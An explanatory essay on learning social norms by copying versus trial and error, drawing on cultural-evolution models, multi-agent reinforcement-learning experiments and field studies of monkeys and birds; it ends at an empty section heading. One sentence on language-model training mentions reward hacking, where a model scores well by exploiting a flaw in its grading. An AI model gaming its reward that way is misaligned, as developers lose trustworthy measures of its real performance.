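# Imitation and trial and error as ways of learning norms in animals, people and AI agents

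## What is a norm, and how can a learner acquire one?

Social norms are the informal rules of a group, such as what people wear to a funeral or which foods they avoid. They differ from group to group, so every newcomer has to learn them. Newcomers can do this in two basic ways, by copying others or by trying things and learning from the consequences. Biologists and social scientists have studied both methods in animals and people for decades. Developers now use both to train AI systems, partly on examples of good conduct and partly on scores given to the systems' own attempts.

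A norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and uphold with approval or sanctions. A sanction is a penalty that others impose on someone who breaks the norm, from a cold look to exclusion from the group.

Suppose a woman moves to a fishing village where nobody eats a certain reef fish. The fish is common and looks edible, and nobody explains anything to her.

### What people do, approve of and punish

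A newcomer to a village can see that the villagers don't eat a certain fish, but that alone doesn't make it a norm, since they may all dislike the taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, a collective habit that people follow whether or not their neighbours do. Williams and Gibbs, in *Norms*, an older reference article, also write that a norm is a shared standard and "not a statistical average of actual behavior".

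The villagers' approval is harder to see. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they believe both that others will follow it (an empirical expectation) and that others think people ought to follow it (a normative expectation). People can be wrong about either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords were. Similarly, each household in the village could be privately indifferent to the fish but sure that the neighbours would be shocked.

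Scholars disagree about whether a norm needs punishment. Anthropologists have described norms that carry no sanctions, and people often follow a norm even when nobody could catch them breaking it. By contrast, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) defines behaviour as normative when a widely shared, conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it. These views differ less than they seem to, because the paper also counts smiles, praise and gossip as sanctions. A definition that includes norms upheld by either approval or punishment covers most of the disputed cases.

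A definition of norms that required neither expectations nor punishment would be too broad. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes distinguishes three kinds of normative behaviour: compliance, enforcement and commentary, which correspond roughly to doing, punishing and voicing approval. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* challenges her account on which of these a norm requires. Female fruit flies that watch other females choose mates later prefer males of the same colour, which creates local traditions. If socially learned compliance were enough, fruit flies would have norms. Under the definition used here, they have a tradition, since there is no sign that one fly expects anything of another or punishes it for an unusual choice.

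Real fishing communities have rules similar to the invented one. *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* describes fisher households in Komodo District, Indonesia, where breastfeeding women are not supposed to eat parrotfish or rabbitfish, which the women say upset the child's stomach. The rule passes from mother to mother. A woman who ignores it is "disobeying her mother", although people accept that the choice is hers. These households therefore have a shared practice, a clear view of what a woman ought to do, and a sanction that is little more than a reproach.

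### Copying the avoiders

Copying, or imitation, means adopting a behaviour because others show it, though some psychologists reserve "imitation" for matching another's body movements. Leibo and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Millikan, treat a behaviour as reproduced from a source only if a change in the source would have changed the behaviour. The newcomer who avoids the fish, as the villagers do, is copying them if she would have eaten it had she found them eating it. If she avoids it because she dislikes all fish, she matches the village by coincidence.

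A demonstration is an example of behaviour that a learner can copy. Learning this way requires people to watch and behaviour that is visible. Avoidance is hard to see, because at most meals nobody is eating any particular fish, whether or not it is forbidden. A newcomer learning which fish to avoid will learn more from seeing one fisherman throw a good specimen back than from watching a week of dinners. Watching others also lets her learn without risking illness or her standing in the group.

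But she doesn't learn why people avoid the fish. It may be poisonous, forbidden by their religion or unpleasant to eat, and each reason has different implications for whether to eat a similar fish from the next bay, or what to do in a famine. The practice may also have outlived its purpose. In *Cognitive culture*, a review of research on learning from others, Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues warn that copied information can be outdated, misleading or inappropriate to the copier's situation. People evidently don't need a reason to copy, since children reproduce even visibly useless steps, a habit known as over-imitation.

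The number of avoiders is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Modelling cultural evolution* (Jansson, 2026) describes a model in which tourists who know nothing about the food choose among five restaurants. Each tourist picks restaurant *i* with a probability proportional to (*n*ᵢ + 1)^α, where *n*ᵢ is the number of guests already there. With α = 1, which amounts to copying a guest at random, the crowds are uneven but the most popular restaurant changes over the evening. With α above 1, common choices attract more than their share of copiers, and one restaurant comes to dominate. A restaurant can therefore fill up even though none of its guests knew anything about the food. Similarly, two hundred villagers who avoid a fish may each have judged it separately, or the habit may go back to one person's bad meal two generations ago.

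### Eating the fish

The newcomer could instead cook the fish and see what happens. Trial and error, or exploring, means trying behaviours oneself and keeping those followed by good results. It works only if the learner receives feedback and can understand it.

Illness is one of two quite different kinds of feedback she might get. If she is sick within the hour, she will probably blame the fish, but if the poison takes two weeks to act, or only one fish in fifty carries it, she will blame something else or nothing. Rendell and colleagues make the same point about crops. A farmer deciding whether to plant potatoes like everyone else won't know for months how the alternatives would have turned out. In laboratory experiments, people rely more on social information when they have to wait to learn the results of their choices.

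The other is scolding, which she may not recognise. If the neighbours merely stop greeting her, she may put it down to shyness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a sanction works only if its target recognises it as one. Somebody also has to see her eat the fish. If she ate it alone and stayed healthy, she would conclude that eating it is fine, which may be true as far as her health goes, but she would not learn that the village disapproves.

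A learner who eats a fish that the neighbours avoid may fall ill, which is evidence about the fish, or be scolded, which is evidence about the neighbours. A learner who confuses the two will draw the wrong lesson. But exploring has an advantage over pure copying, because someone who eats the fish can discover that it is harmless.

### The same routes in AI systems

Computer scientists have built something very like the reef fish. An agent's policy is its rule for acting, which gives a probability to each available action in each situation the agent can observe. A reward is a number that the agent receives after acting. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on its own attempts by making those that earn high rewards more likely. It usually aims to maximize the discounted total *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number slightly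 below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, put eight such agents at a time in a small grid world with 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. One kind is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, every berry starts to yield that agent 1 point instead of 4. On their own, the agents never learned to avoid it. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, a point lost 100 steps later still counts for about 0.37 of a point now, so the loss still matters. But an agent eats many other berries before the poison acts, which makes it hard to link the loss to the poisonous one.

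In a second version, eating the poisonous berry changed the colour in which other agents saw the eater. Any agent could fire a "punishing beam", which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. Hitting a marked agent also gave the user 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The agents first learned to punish accurately, and then to avoid the berry. They could learn this without discovering that the berry was poisonous, because the punishment came soon enough to learn from.

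The experiment also shows that an agent can learn a rule from punishment without learning what the rule is for. In a third version, a harmless berry was taboo as well as the poisonous one. Until an agent has worked out for itself which berry is poisonous, it can't tell from experience which rule is useful. Adding the pointless rule gave the agents more practice at enforcement, and they avoided the poison better, although it increased their total reward only in the middle stages of training.

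Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by both imitation and trial and error. They learn from demonstrations mainly through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example outputs. A model fine-tuned on a thousand accounts of village dinners where people avoid the reef fish will rarely include the fish when it describes a dinner, whether or not any of the accounts gives a reason. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program grades the model's attempts. This method is only as good as the grading, since a model can score well by exploiting a flaw in it (reward hacking).

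A third process, in-context copying, has no exact equivalent in the village. A model can copy behaviour shown in its input text, sometimes from only a handful of examples, without any change to its weights, the stored numbers that hold what it learned in training. Leibo and colleagues liken this to the brain's quick memory for single episodes, and fine-tuning to the slower process that turns repeated episodes into habit. The effects of fine-tuning carry over to every later conversation, while an example in the text affects the model only while that text is part of its input.

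### How the routes mix

Few learners rely on imitation or trial and error alone. The newcomer can use payoff-biased copying, which means watching who in the village appears to do best and copying them. This lets her benefit from other people's trials. Even a less selective copier gets some of this benefit because, as Rendell and colleagues point out, individuals tend to perform the best behaviour they know, so the behaviours she sees have already been filtered. This filtering works for results that the villagers could detect, but it does little about harm that is hard to notice, such as that of a slow poison.

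A learner can also watch someone else get scolded. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), a study of norm learning in artificial agents, describes sanctions as both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it. An onlooker gets the evidence without being sanctioned. Leibo and colleagues think that this separates sanctions from reward in reinforcement learning. When someone remarks to a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister loses nothing, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave. Experiments with people support the idea that the information matters in its own right. *Punish and Voice* reports that punishment in a public-goods game, where players decide whether to pay into a common pot, raises cooperation more when it also signals the norm. *Individuals adapt how they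 punish social norm violations through social observation* reports that people also learn how to punish by watching others do it.

AI developers can deliberately combine imitation with trial and error. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses a method in which a model trained on examples of good and bad conduct, taken for instance from children's stories, steers an agent's reinforcement learning. The agent still explores, but the model biases it towards conduct like the good examples. The weakness comes from the imitation, because old stories may teach norms that people have since dropped.

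Leibo, Köster and colleagues (2022) argue in *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?* that copying is itself a product of trial and error. In the right environments, they say, generic reward-driven learning is enough to produce it, without deliberation or a built-in instinct to imitate. This applies both to copying to get a result and to copying a ritual form for its own sake. A learner that finds food by following a skilled forager is rewarded for following. If others punish deviation, the learner does better by matching them exactly, even when the details have no other effect.

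There is decent evidence that imitation is learned in some way. Heyes (2016), in *Homo imitans?*, reviews the experiments on newborns and finds a reliable matching effect for only one gesture, sticking out the tongue, and even that effect looks too unspecific to be imitation. She argues that babies learn to imitate by linking sights and movements that occur together, as when a baby opens her mouth while a parent mimics her or while she faces a mirror. This explanation doesn't rely on reward, so the learning isn't strictly trial and error. Reward matters later, when children and adults are more likely to imitate actions that turned out well for the person they observed than actions that got that person punished.

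Jagiello, Heyes and Whitehouse raise a more serious objection in *Bifocal Stance Theory*. They argue that it is easy to explain how agents come to enforce norms once something in their surroundings already encourages enforcement, and ask where the first generation of enforcers came from. The berry game doesn't answer this, because its designers wrote the taboo into the environment and rewarded agents for upholding it. Köster and colleagues say plainly that they have not shown norms emerging.

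In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes suggests how people might begin to enforce a norm. People and other animals like what is familiar and find the unexpected unpleasant. Someone who sees an unfamiliar act may feel bad and be less friendly to whoever did it, even with no norm in mind. If nobody in a village happened to eat the fish, the villagers could then begin to frown on eating it. The evidence for that last step is indirect (people put in a good mood by unrelated videos donate more and punish less than angry people do), so the origin of enforcement still seems to be an open problem. It makes little difference to a newcomer, who joins a group that already enforces the norm.

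## When does copying pay better than exploring?

Copying spares a newcomer risks that others have already taken, but it stops being the better choice once enough others copy too. The anthropologist Rogers showed this in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988). In a dispute over human evolution, some of his colleagues had argued that learned behaviour must be good for the learner, because natural selection would have removed the capacity for culture if culture had harmed the people who had it. Rogers invented an animal, the "snerdwump", for which this argument fails.

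### Rogers's model

The version below follows the simplified rules that later authors use. Rogers's own equations give the same results for these numbers.

In each generation, one behaviour suits the environment and raises an animal's fitness (roughly, how many offspring it leaves) from 1 to 2. An explorer always finds this behaviour, but searching lowers its fitness by *c* = 0.4, leaving it at 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 whatever the others do. A copier loses no fitness to searching and takes the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. The environment changes between generations with probability *v* = 0.1, and when it does, every behaviour the previous generation learned is wrong. Offspring inherit their parent's way of learning, so the way that gives higher fitness spreads.

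A copier gets the benefit only if the animal it copies was right and the environment hasn't changed since. If a share *q* of the previous generation was right, a copier's fitness is

1 + (1 − *v*)*q*.

The share *q* depends on how many copiers there are. If copiers make up a share *x* of the population, then all of the explorers are right, and so are (1 − *v*)*q* of the copiers. On average over many generations,

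*q* = (1 − *x*) + *x*(1 − *v*)*q*, which gives *q* = (1 − *x*) / (1 − *x*(1 − *v*)).

A lone copier among explorers always copies someone who was right. It earns 1.9 against their 1.6, so copying spreads. As copying becomes more common, copiers more often copy each other, and their information may be many generations old. If nobody explored, everyone would be permanently wrong after the first change in the environment.

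| Share of copiers | Share of population that is right | Copier's fitness | Explorer's fitness | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 1/2 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 1.60 | 1.71 |
| 5/6 | 0.67 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 19/20 | 0.34 | 1.31 | 1.60 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 |

Copying stops spreading when both types have the same fitness, which happens when 1 + 0.9*q* = 1.6, or *q* = 2/3. Putting this into the formula for *q* gives *x* = 5/6. One animal in six still explores, and average fitness is 1.6, the same as before the first copier appeared.

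This result became known as Rogers' paradox because many researchers believed that culture explains why humans have done so well, yet in the model five-sixths of the population rely on culture and gain nothing from it. Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, remark that the result isn't really paradoxical and only violates many researchers' intuitions. Explorers always earn 1.6, and copying spreads until it has no advantage over exploring, much as drivers take a short cut until it is no faster than the main road.

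The table also shows that some copying would be good for the population. Average fitness is highest, at 1.71, when four in nine are explorers. But copiers in that mix earn 1.8, more than explorers do, so copying keeps spreading until the gain is gone. Economists call this a free-rider problem. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, a review, describes models in which people who can watch each other's trials explore less than would be best for the group. Several experiments have found that people explore less in groups, although the review calls the evidence mixed.

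The stable share of copiers is (*c* − *v*) / (*c*(1 − *v*)), where *c* is the fraction of the benefit lost to exploring and *v* is the chance that the environment has changed. So copying gets started only if *c* is greater than *v*. With *c* = 0.4, copiers make up about 98% of the population when *v* is 0.01, 36% when it is 0.3, and none once it reaches 0.4. Rogers points out that if the environment hardly ever changes, selection will favour fixed behaviour that needs no learning, rather than copying.

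Rogers used the model to guess which human behaviours should fit their environment closely. Aché foragers in Paraguay choose their prey much as a simple evolutionary model predicts. He suggested this is because the supply of each food changes too fast for tradition to be a good guide, so people have to judge for themselves. Hunting techniques are easier to copy and slower to go out of date, so he expected them to match local conditions less well.

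Rogers still thought that human culture plainly helps people, and that the benefit must come from something his model leaves out. His copiers don't seek out successful animals or prefer better behaviours. They never improve what they copy, and they copy even when their information is poor. Most later work adds one or more of the missing abilities.

### Copy first, explore if it fails

In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) model a "critical learner", an animal that copies first and explores only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory.

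With the same numbers as before, suppose everyone is a critical learner. In nine generations out of ten, the environment hasn't changed, so the copied behaviour works and fitness is 2. In the tenth, the copied behaviour fails and everyone explores, which reduces fitness by 0.4 to 1.6. Average fitness is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 1.96, close to the maximum of 2.

Critical learning can also spread when it first appears in a population. In Rogers's stable mix, a copied behaviour works 60% of the time, so a single critical learner would earn 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1.6 = 1.84 while everyone around it earned 1.6. Unlike plain copiers, critical learners don't do worse as they become more common, because each of them explores when copying fails and leaves a working behaviour for the next generation to copy.

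The result holds even when exploring often fails. In *Model 18*, an online tutorial that simulates both models, exploration succeeds only half the time, at a cost of 0.2, and critical learners still take over almost completely. According to Enquist and colleagues, the strategy resists all competitors unless copying is very inaccurate, copying costs much more than exploring, or the environment is highly variable.

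All of this assumes that a learner can tell when a copied behaviour has failed. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) state this assumption in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, where learners can know that a behaviour doesn't match the environment without knowing which one would. The assumption is reasonable for cracking nuts, since the nut either opens or doesn't.

Suppose critical learners notice only a share *d* of their failures and keep the wrong behaviour the rest of the time. The share who end up with the right behaviour then settles at *d* / (0.1 + 0.9*d*), and average fitness is 1 + 0.96*d* / (0.1 + 0.9*d*). If they notice half of their failures, they still average 1.87, because the next generation may catch a mistake that one generation misses. If they notice fewer than one in seven, they average less than 1.6 and would do better to explore without copying.

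Norms are often at the bad end of this range. Suppose that the reef fish in the newcomer's village was once poisonous but no longer is. She copies the villagers, eats something else and feels fine. Her copied behaviour is out of date, but nothing she experiences will tell her so, because she could find out only by eating the fish. A critical learner explores after a failure, and avoiding something rarely produces a visible failure. (This is also one way in which harmful practices survive.)

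Rogers himself raised a further problem with applying these models to norms. He assumed that a behaviour's payoff doesn't depend on how many others show it. That may hold for farming or foraging, but the success of social behaviour usually does depend on what other people are doing, and he called his model "probably a poor guide" to it. Driving is an extreme case, because the right side of the road is whichever side most drivers use, and trying the other could be fatal. Enforcement makes other norms more like this. As long as the villagers scold anyone who eats the fish, a newcomer has a reason to avoid it, whether or not it is safe.

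So the case for copying norms is stronger than in Rogers's model, at least for the individual, and critical learners provide weaker correction than in Enquist's model.

The critical learner also does less well when behaviours can improve without limit. *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning* (Ehn and Laland, 2012) models solutions that can be refined any number of times, as when someone sharpens a stone axe, drills a hole in it and adds a handle. Rogers' paradox returns for plain copiers in this model. If every refinement is equally valuable, critical learning is no longer stable, because whenever one more round of exploring is worthwhile, so is the next. A critical learner would do better to copy and then always try to improve on what it copied. Exploring first and copying only when that fails still raises average fitness.

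### The 2010 tournament

Models like these compare a few strategies that their authors thought of. For *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) instead offered a €10,000 prize for the best strategy and received 104 entries, mostly from academics in a wide range of disciplines.

Each simulated agent faced 100 possible behaviours, like a row of slot machines with different payouts. A few paid well and most paid little, and each payoff had some chance of changing in every round. An agent had one move per round:

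- **Innovate** told the agent the exact payoff of a random behaviour that it didn't know yet.
- **Observe** showed it a behaviour that another agent was performing, with an estimate of the payoff. Either could be wrong.
- **Exploit** performed a behaviour that the agent already knew, and was the only move that earned anything.

Each agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round, and agents with higher average earnings were more likely to leave offspring that used the same strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population in the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation. The strategies first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed together under a range of conditions.

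The organisers had set Innovate and Observe to take one round each. The best strategies hardly ever used Innovate, although most theory at the time predicted that a mixture of the two would win. The winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing and gave older information less weight. Across all the entries, the two strongest predictors of success were the share of learning moves that were Observe and consistency about when to start exploiting. Consistency mattered because strategies that sometimes waited too long did badly. Too much learning of either kind also lowered scores, because learning moves earned nothing. The best entries did most of their learning just after payoffs had dropped, which is close to what a critical learner does.

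Copying worked well because of the filtering described earlier, in which agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew. If payoffs follow the tournament's distribution and average 1, the best of ten random behaviours has an average payoff of about 2.9. Observing an agent that knows ten behaviours is therefore worth nearly three times as much as a random trial, even though that agent isn't trying to teach. Rogers's copiers miss most of this benefit because each of his animals has only one behaviour.

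The tournament's copiers had other advantages over Rogers's. They remembered several behaviours and could compare the payoffs, so a bad observation wasted one round but didn't commit them to the behaviour they had copied. Copying errors also sometimes gave an agent a behaviour it hadn't seen, which brought new behaviours into a population where few agents innovated.

This makes the result good evidence about skills such as foraging, and weaker evidence about norms. As in Rogers's model, payoffs didn't depend on what other agents did, and nobody punished anyone. The filtering would probably still work in a village with a taboo, but differently. People there perform in public what their neighbours will accept, so a newcomer who copies them gets behaviour that has passed a test of approval and may never have passed a test of usefulness. That is helpful if her aim is to fit in. (Researchers have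 since rerun the tournament with language models as players.)

### When to copy, and whom

Rogers's copiers choose whom to copy at random. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* suggests that random copying accounts for only a very small minority of copying in the wild. Theorists therefore study rules about when and whom to copy.

In the models, copying does best under these conditions:

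- Exploring is costly or dangerous, as with unfamiliar foods or predators.
- The learner is uncertain, because it has no relevant experience or can't tell which situation it is in.
- The environment changes often enough for learning to be worthwhile, but slowly enough that last year's answer usually still works.
- The people or animals on view face the same environment as the learner.
- Copying is cheap and fairly accurate.

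A newcomer to a village meets most of these conditions. She knows little, she may lose her neighbours' goodwill if she makes mistakes, and the villagers she can copy live in the same place as she does.

*Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* reports that researchers have documented at least 26 copying rules since the 1980s.

| Rule | Why it can work | How it can go wrong |
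|---|---|---|
| Copy when exploring is costly | Others have already paid for the information | The learner can't cheaply check what it copied |
| Copy when uncertain | Others may know more | They may be uncertain too, and copying each other |
| Copy when dissatisfied | It needs no knowledge of how others are doing | A poor result may be bad luck |
| Copy the majority | Many people's experience may lie behind a common behaviour | It protects a common mistake |
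| Copy the successful | Their behaviour may explain their success | The learner may copy traits that had nothing to do with it |
| Copy what pays better | It spreads improvements quickly | It rewards lucky gambles |
| Copy relatives and friends | They often share the learner's circumstances and have less reason to mislead | They may know only what the learner knows |
| Copy the old | They have survived | Their knowledge may be out of date |

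Copying the majority and copying whatever pays can give very different results. *Model 19*, from the same series of tutorials as Model 18, adds both rules to the critical learner. Each learner looks at three random members of the previous generation. A payoff-biased learner adopts the right behaviour if any of the three shows it. A conformist chooses each behaviour with a probability proportional to the cube of the number who show it, so if two of the three show the same behaviour, the conformist copies it eight times out of nine. If 70% of the population is right, 97% of payoff-biased learners copy the right behaviour, compared with 76% of conformists and 70% of random copiers. If only 30% is right, the figures are 66%, 24% and 30%. Conformity therefore does better than random copying when most people are already right, and worse when most are wrong.

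Payoff bias looks far better, but the model assumes that these learners can recognise the right behaviour when they see it. The critical learner needs the same ability, but only for its own behaviour, whereas payoff-biased learners also need it for other people's. This assumption may be even harder to meet for norms, because a newcomer can see who has the biggest boat but not whether avoiding the reef fish had anything to do with it.

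In *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution*, Cox and Adams (2026) show how much the ability to judge which solutions are worth copying matters. They simulated 100 very simple neural networks that learned partly from data and partly from each other. One network started with a hard-to-find solution, and the other 99 started with an easier one. When the networks learned equally from everyone, the single network ended up with the majority's solution. When they learned much more from networks close to the harder solution, the other 99 all adopted it. But Cox and Adams had decided in advance which solution should count for more, and real learners have to work that out themselves.

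Even a learner who can see others' payoffs shouldn't always copy whoever did better. In risky environments, doing so can lead a whole population to the option with the worst average payoff, because those who did best on a given day are often those who took a risk and got lucky. In the models, a safer rule is to copy with a probability that rises with the difference in payoffs. Another rule works about as well: drop one's own behaviour more readily the lower its payoff, then copy someone at random. This second rule is easier to follow because the learner has to judge only its own results.

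*Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that a simple, general process of learning from reward explains many rules for copying, so learners may not need a separate instinct for each one. For instance, a person who has often done well by copying successful people would learn to keep doing it.

### Neighbours and elders

In the models so far, anyone could copy anyone. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland put 6,400 simulated individuals on a grid, where they could copy only their eight neighbours and offspring settled next to their parents. Plain copying led to a worse outcome than in Rogers's model. Over a range of costs, copiers took over almost completely even though average fitness fell below that of a population of explorers.

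The damage comes from the borders between groups. A copier living next to an explorer gets fresh information without exploring and out-reproduces the explorer, so the copiers' border moves outwards. Copiers behind the border are surrounded by other copiers and do badly, but no explorers are close enough to outcompete them. When population size in the model depended on fitness, some populations shrank, and in the harshest versions they died out.

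Plain copying did raise average fitness when there were only a few possible environments and exploring carried a large fitness penalty, partly because offspring started out with the behaviour of parents who had done well. Critical learners also largely avoided the problem. But when conditions varied from place to place, so that neighbours often needed different behaviours, critical learners lost some of their advantage. They often copied something unsuitable and then took the penalty for exploring as well. Over a wide range of such conditions, it was better to explore first and copy only if that failed. This suggests that a newcomer to a village should be careful about copying people from the next village.

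Age makes less difference to the basic result. Deffner and McElreath added overlapping generations to Rogers's model and found that random copying still left the population no better off. If the right behaviour helps individuals survive, though, those who reach old age are more likely to have it. The old are most likely to be right when the environment is stable and the right behaviour is hard to find but important for survival. But a tendency to copy the old evolved in the simulations only when copying was prone to error. A tendency to copy the young could evolve as a compromise between copying and exploring, because the young have learned more recently.

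### Agents that learned to copy

All of these models start with a fixed set of ways to learn, and selection only determines which of them spread. Computer scientists have also tested the idea that an agent can learn to copy through reward.

Ndousse and colleagues did this in an early navigation game called GoalCycle, in which agents had to visit a set of goals in an order they weren't told. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022) built a harder, three-dimensional version and noted that the earlier agents couldn't remember a demonstration within the same episode and could handle only a limited range of tasks.

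In the newer game, an agent moves over bumpy ground among coloured spheres. It gains a point for each sphere it enters in the right order and loses a point for a wrong one. The order changes from game to game, and its reverse also counts as right. An agent that guesses has a one in three chance of picking a right order with four spheres, but only one in sixty with six. The agent can look for the order by experimenting or follow an expert that knows it.

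The team trained its agents by reinforcement learning, with no recordings of people to imitate and no reward for imitation itself. The agents still learned to follow the expert and to repeat its route after it had left, and they could do the same with human players in worlds they had never seen. This was possible partly because the agents had a memory, the training tasks varied widely, and the experts disappeared partway through. The team also trained the agents to predict where the expert was, which directed their attention to it.

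An agent that follows a good route might have found it by itself rather than copied it, so the team used a test from research on animals. Every task had two equally good solutions, the order and its reverse, and the expert showed only one. The agents consistently used the one they were shown.

The team also gives a short proof that an agent can't learn to copy from reward in a simple world where it can see everything that determines its reward and can learn a separate response to every situation. The expert's actions add no information there, so the agent gains nothing by attending to them. In the navigation game, by contrast, the expert knew the order of the spheres, which was hidden from the agent.

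## When do animals and people copy in the field?

The designer of a model decides what each animal knows and how much each behaviour benefits it, but field researchers have to find this out. Many therefore introduce something new, such as an unfamiliar food or a puzzle with two solutions, and watch which choice spreads.

### Vervet monkeys and coloured maize

*Potent Social Learning and Conformity Shape a Wild Primate's Foraging Decisions* (van de Waal, Borgeaud and Whiten, 2013) describes an experiment with 109 wild vervet monkeys in four groups in South Africa. The researchers gave each group a box of pink maize and a box of blue. They made the blue maize taste foul for two groups and the pink maize taste foul for the other two. National Geographic reports that they used aloe extract because the monkeys readily ate maize treated with vinegar or chilli. The monkeys soon ate only the colour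 that tasted good.

Four to six months later the researchers offered food of both colours again, with nothing added to either, and the adults kept to the colour they had learned to eat. By then the groups had infants who had never tasted either food. According to the University of St Andrews' *Case Study 4*, 26 of the 27 infants first ate the colour their mother preferred. The models predict this, since the infants had no experience of the food and their mothers did.

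Adult male vervets move between groups. The University of St Andrews' *Culture vultures* (2013) reports that ten of them joined a group that ate food of a colour their old group had learned to avoid. Nine switched to that colour at once. The tenth, who was the top-ranking male in his new group, did not.

This fits the prediction that newcomers copy locals, who know the place better. But there were only ten males, and nobody recorded what each saw before he chose. Each may have followed the majority, a high-ranking female or the first monkey he saw eating. Van de Waal and colleagues call the colour preference a norm, but they don't report that the monkeys objected to anyone eating the other colour, so it counts here as a tradition.

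### Great tits and puzzle boxes

In *Experimentally induced innovations lead to persistent culture via conformity in wild birds*, Aplin, Farine and colleagues studied great tits in Wytham Woods in England, where over 90% of the birds carried electronic tags. They built a box with a door that a bird could slide either left or right to get a mealworm. They caught two males from each of eight local populations. They trained the males from two populations to push right and those from three others to push left, and they gave the males from the remaining three no training. Then they released the birds and put three boxes in each area.

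In the five populations with trained males, an average of 75% of the birds solved the box over 20 days of access, compared with 9% to 53% in the other three. Birds that spent more time with solvers learned faster. Each population with trained males mostly used the side those males had introduced, and this preference grew stronger over time, even though at least one bird in each had found the other side within six days. The next winter the team put boxes back in two of these populations. Only about 40% of the birds had been there the year before, but both populations still favoured their original side.

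Nobody disputes that copying kept an arbitrary habit going, but researchers disagree about how the birds copied. Aplin and colleagues believe the birds were conformist, meaning that the majority's technique attracted a larger share of learners than the share of birds already using it. If you plot a learner's chance of adopting a technique against the share of others using it, random copying gives a straight line and conformist copying gives an S-shaped curve. The tits' first solutions followed the S-shaped curve. Of 14 birds that moved to a population with the opposite habit, ten switched and only three kept their old preference.

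### Were the tits conformists?

In *Conformity and its look-a-likes*, van Leeuwen, Kendal and colleagues object that Aplin and colleagues counted pushes instead of birds. If one bird pushes left six times and four others each push right once, most pushes are to the left but most birds push right. The difference matters because a majority is informative only if it pools the experience of many individuals. They also suggest that the birds that switched may simply have trusted recent observations over their own experience, or copied because they were uncertain.

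Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018) answered the complaint about counting in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, where they reported that a reanalysis that counted birds gave the same result.

A deeper problem is that an S-shaped curve may not require conformists. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, produced such curves in simulations where nobody was biased towards the majority. In one version, everyone copied at random from the same few demonstrators. Suppose 60% of a flock pushes left, but learners copy at random from only the five most active birds, four of which push left. Learners will then push left 80% of the time, which looks like conformity. In another version, everyone preferred the same one of the two techniques.

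Smaldino and colleagues reply that the curve from shared preferences is an artefact. Each simulation began with about half the population using each technique, and the preferred technique then became more common. Pooling simulations with different preferences joined two straight lines into something like an S. In their *Reply to 'Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission'* (2018), Acerbi and colleagues accept that this partly explains the curve, but say that real experiments pool groups too. They also argued that the tit data contained enough observations to produce a false S, but withdrew that argument in an *Author Correction* (2019) because they had misread a threshold for each bird as a threshold for all the birds combined.

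A shared preference seems unlikely to explain the tits' behaviour, since the untrained populations had no consistent favourite side. A few influential demonstrators are a more plausible explanation, since trained tits in a later aviary experiment used the box about five times as often as the others. Conformist copying is still a reasonable interpretation of the wild data, but ruling out the influence of a few demonstrators would require a record of which birds each learner watched.

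In the aviary experiment, reported in *Immigrant birds learn from socially observed differences in payoffs when their environment changes*, Chimento, Alarcón-Nieto and Aplin (2024) also tested what happens when birds move. They put 144 wild-caught tits into 18 groups, each with one trained bird. Once a habit had spread, they moved pairs of birds to a group with the opposite habit overnight, while the birds slept in their nest boxes. Some woke up among different foliage, and for some the side the residents used now gave better food than the side they had used before.

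| Foliage in new aviary | Food on residents' side | Birds that moved | Used residents' side on first day (model estimate) | Used residents' side over 14 days (average per bird) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Better | 9 | 90% | 89% |
| Same | Better | 5 | 50% | 84% |
| Different | Equal | 11 | 1% | 27% |
| Same | Equal | 8 | 7% | 21% |

Most birds kept their old habit when switching brought no better food. This is hard to reconcile with the ten wild birds that switched sides for the same mealworm, and it counts against the idea that tits follow a local majority just because it is the majority.

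When switching did bring better rewards, birds in unfamiliar foliage switched faster. Chimento and colleagues think these birds noticed what the residents were carrying away in their bills, while birds in familiar foliage mostly found the better side by trying it. This explanation is tentative because it rests on 14 birds and the range of plausible values for the effect of others' rewards includes zero.

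### When some techniques work better

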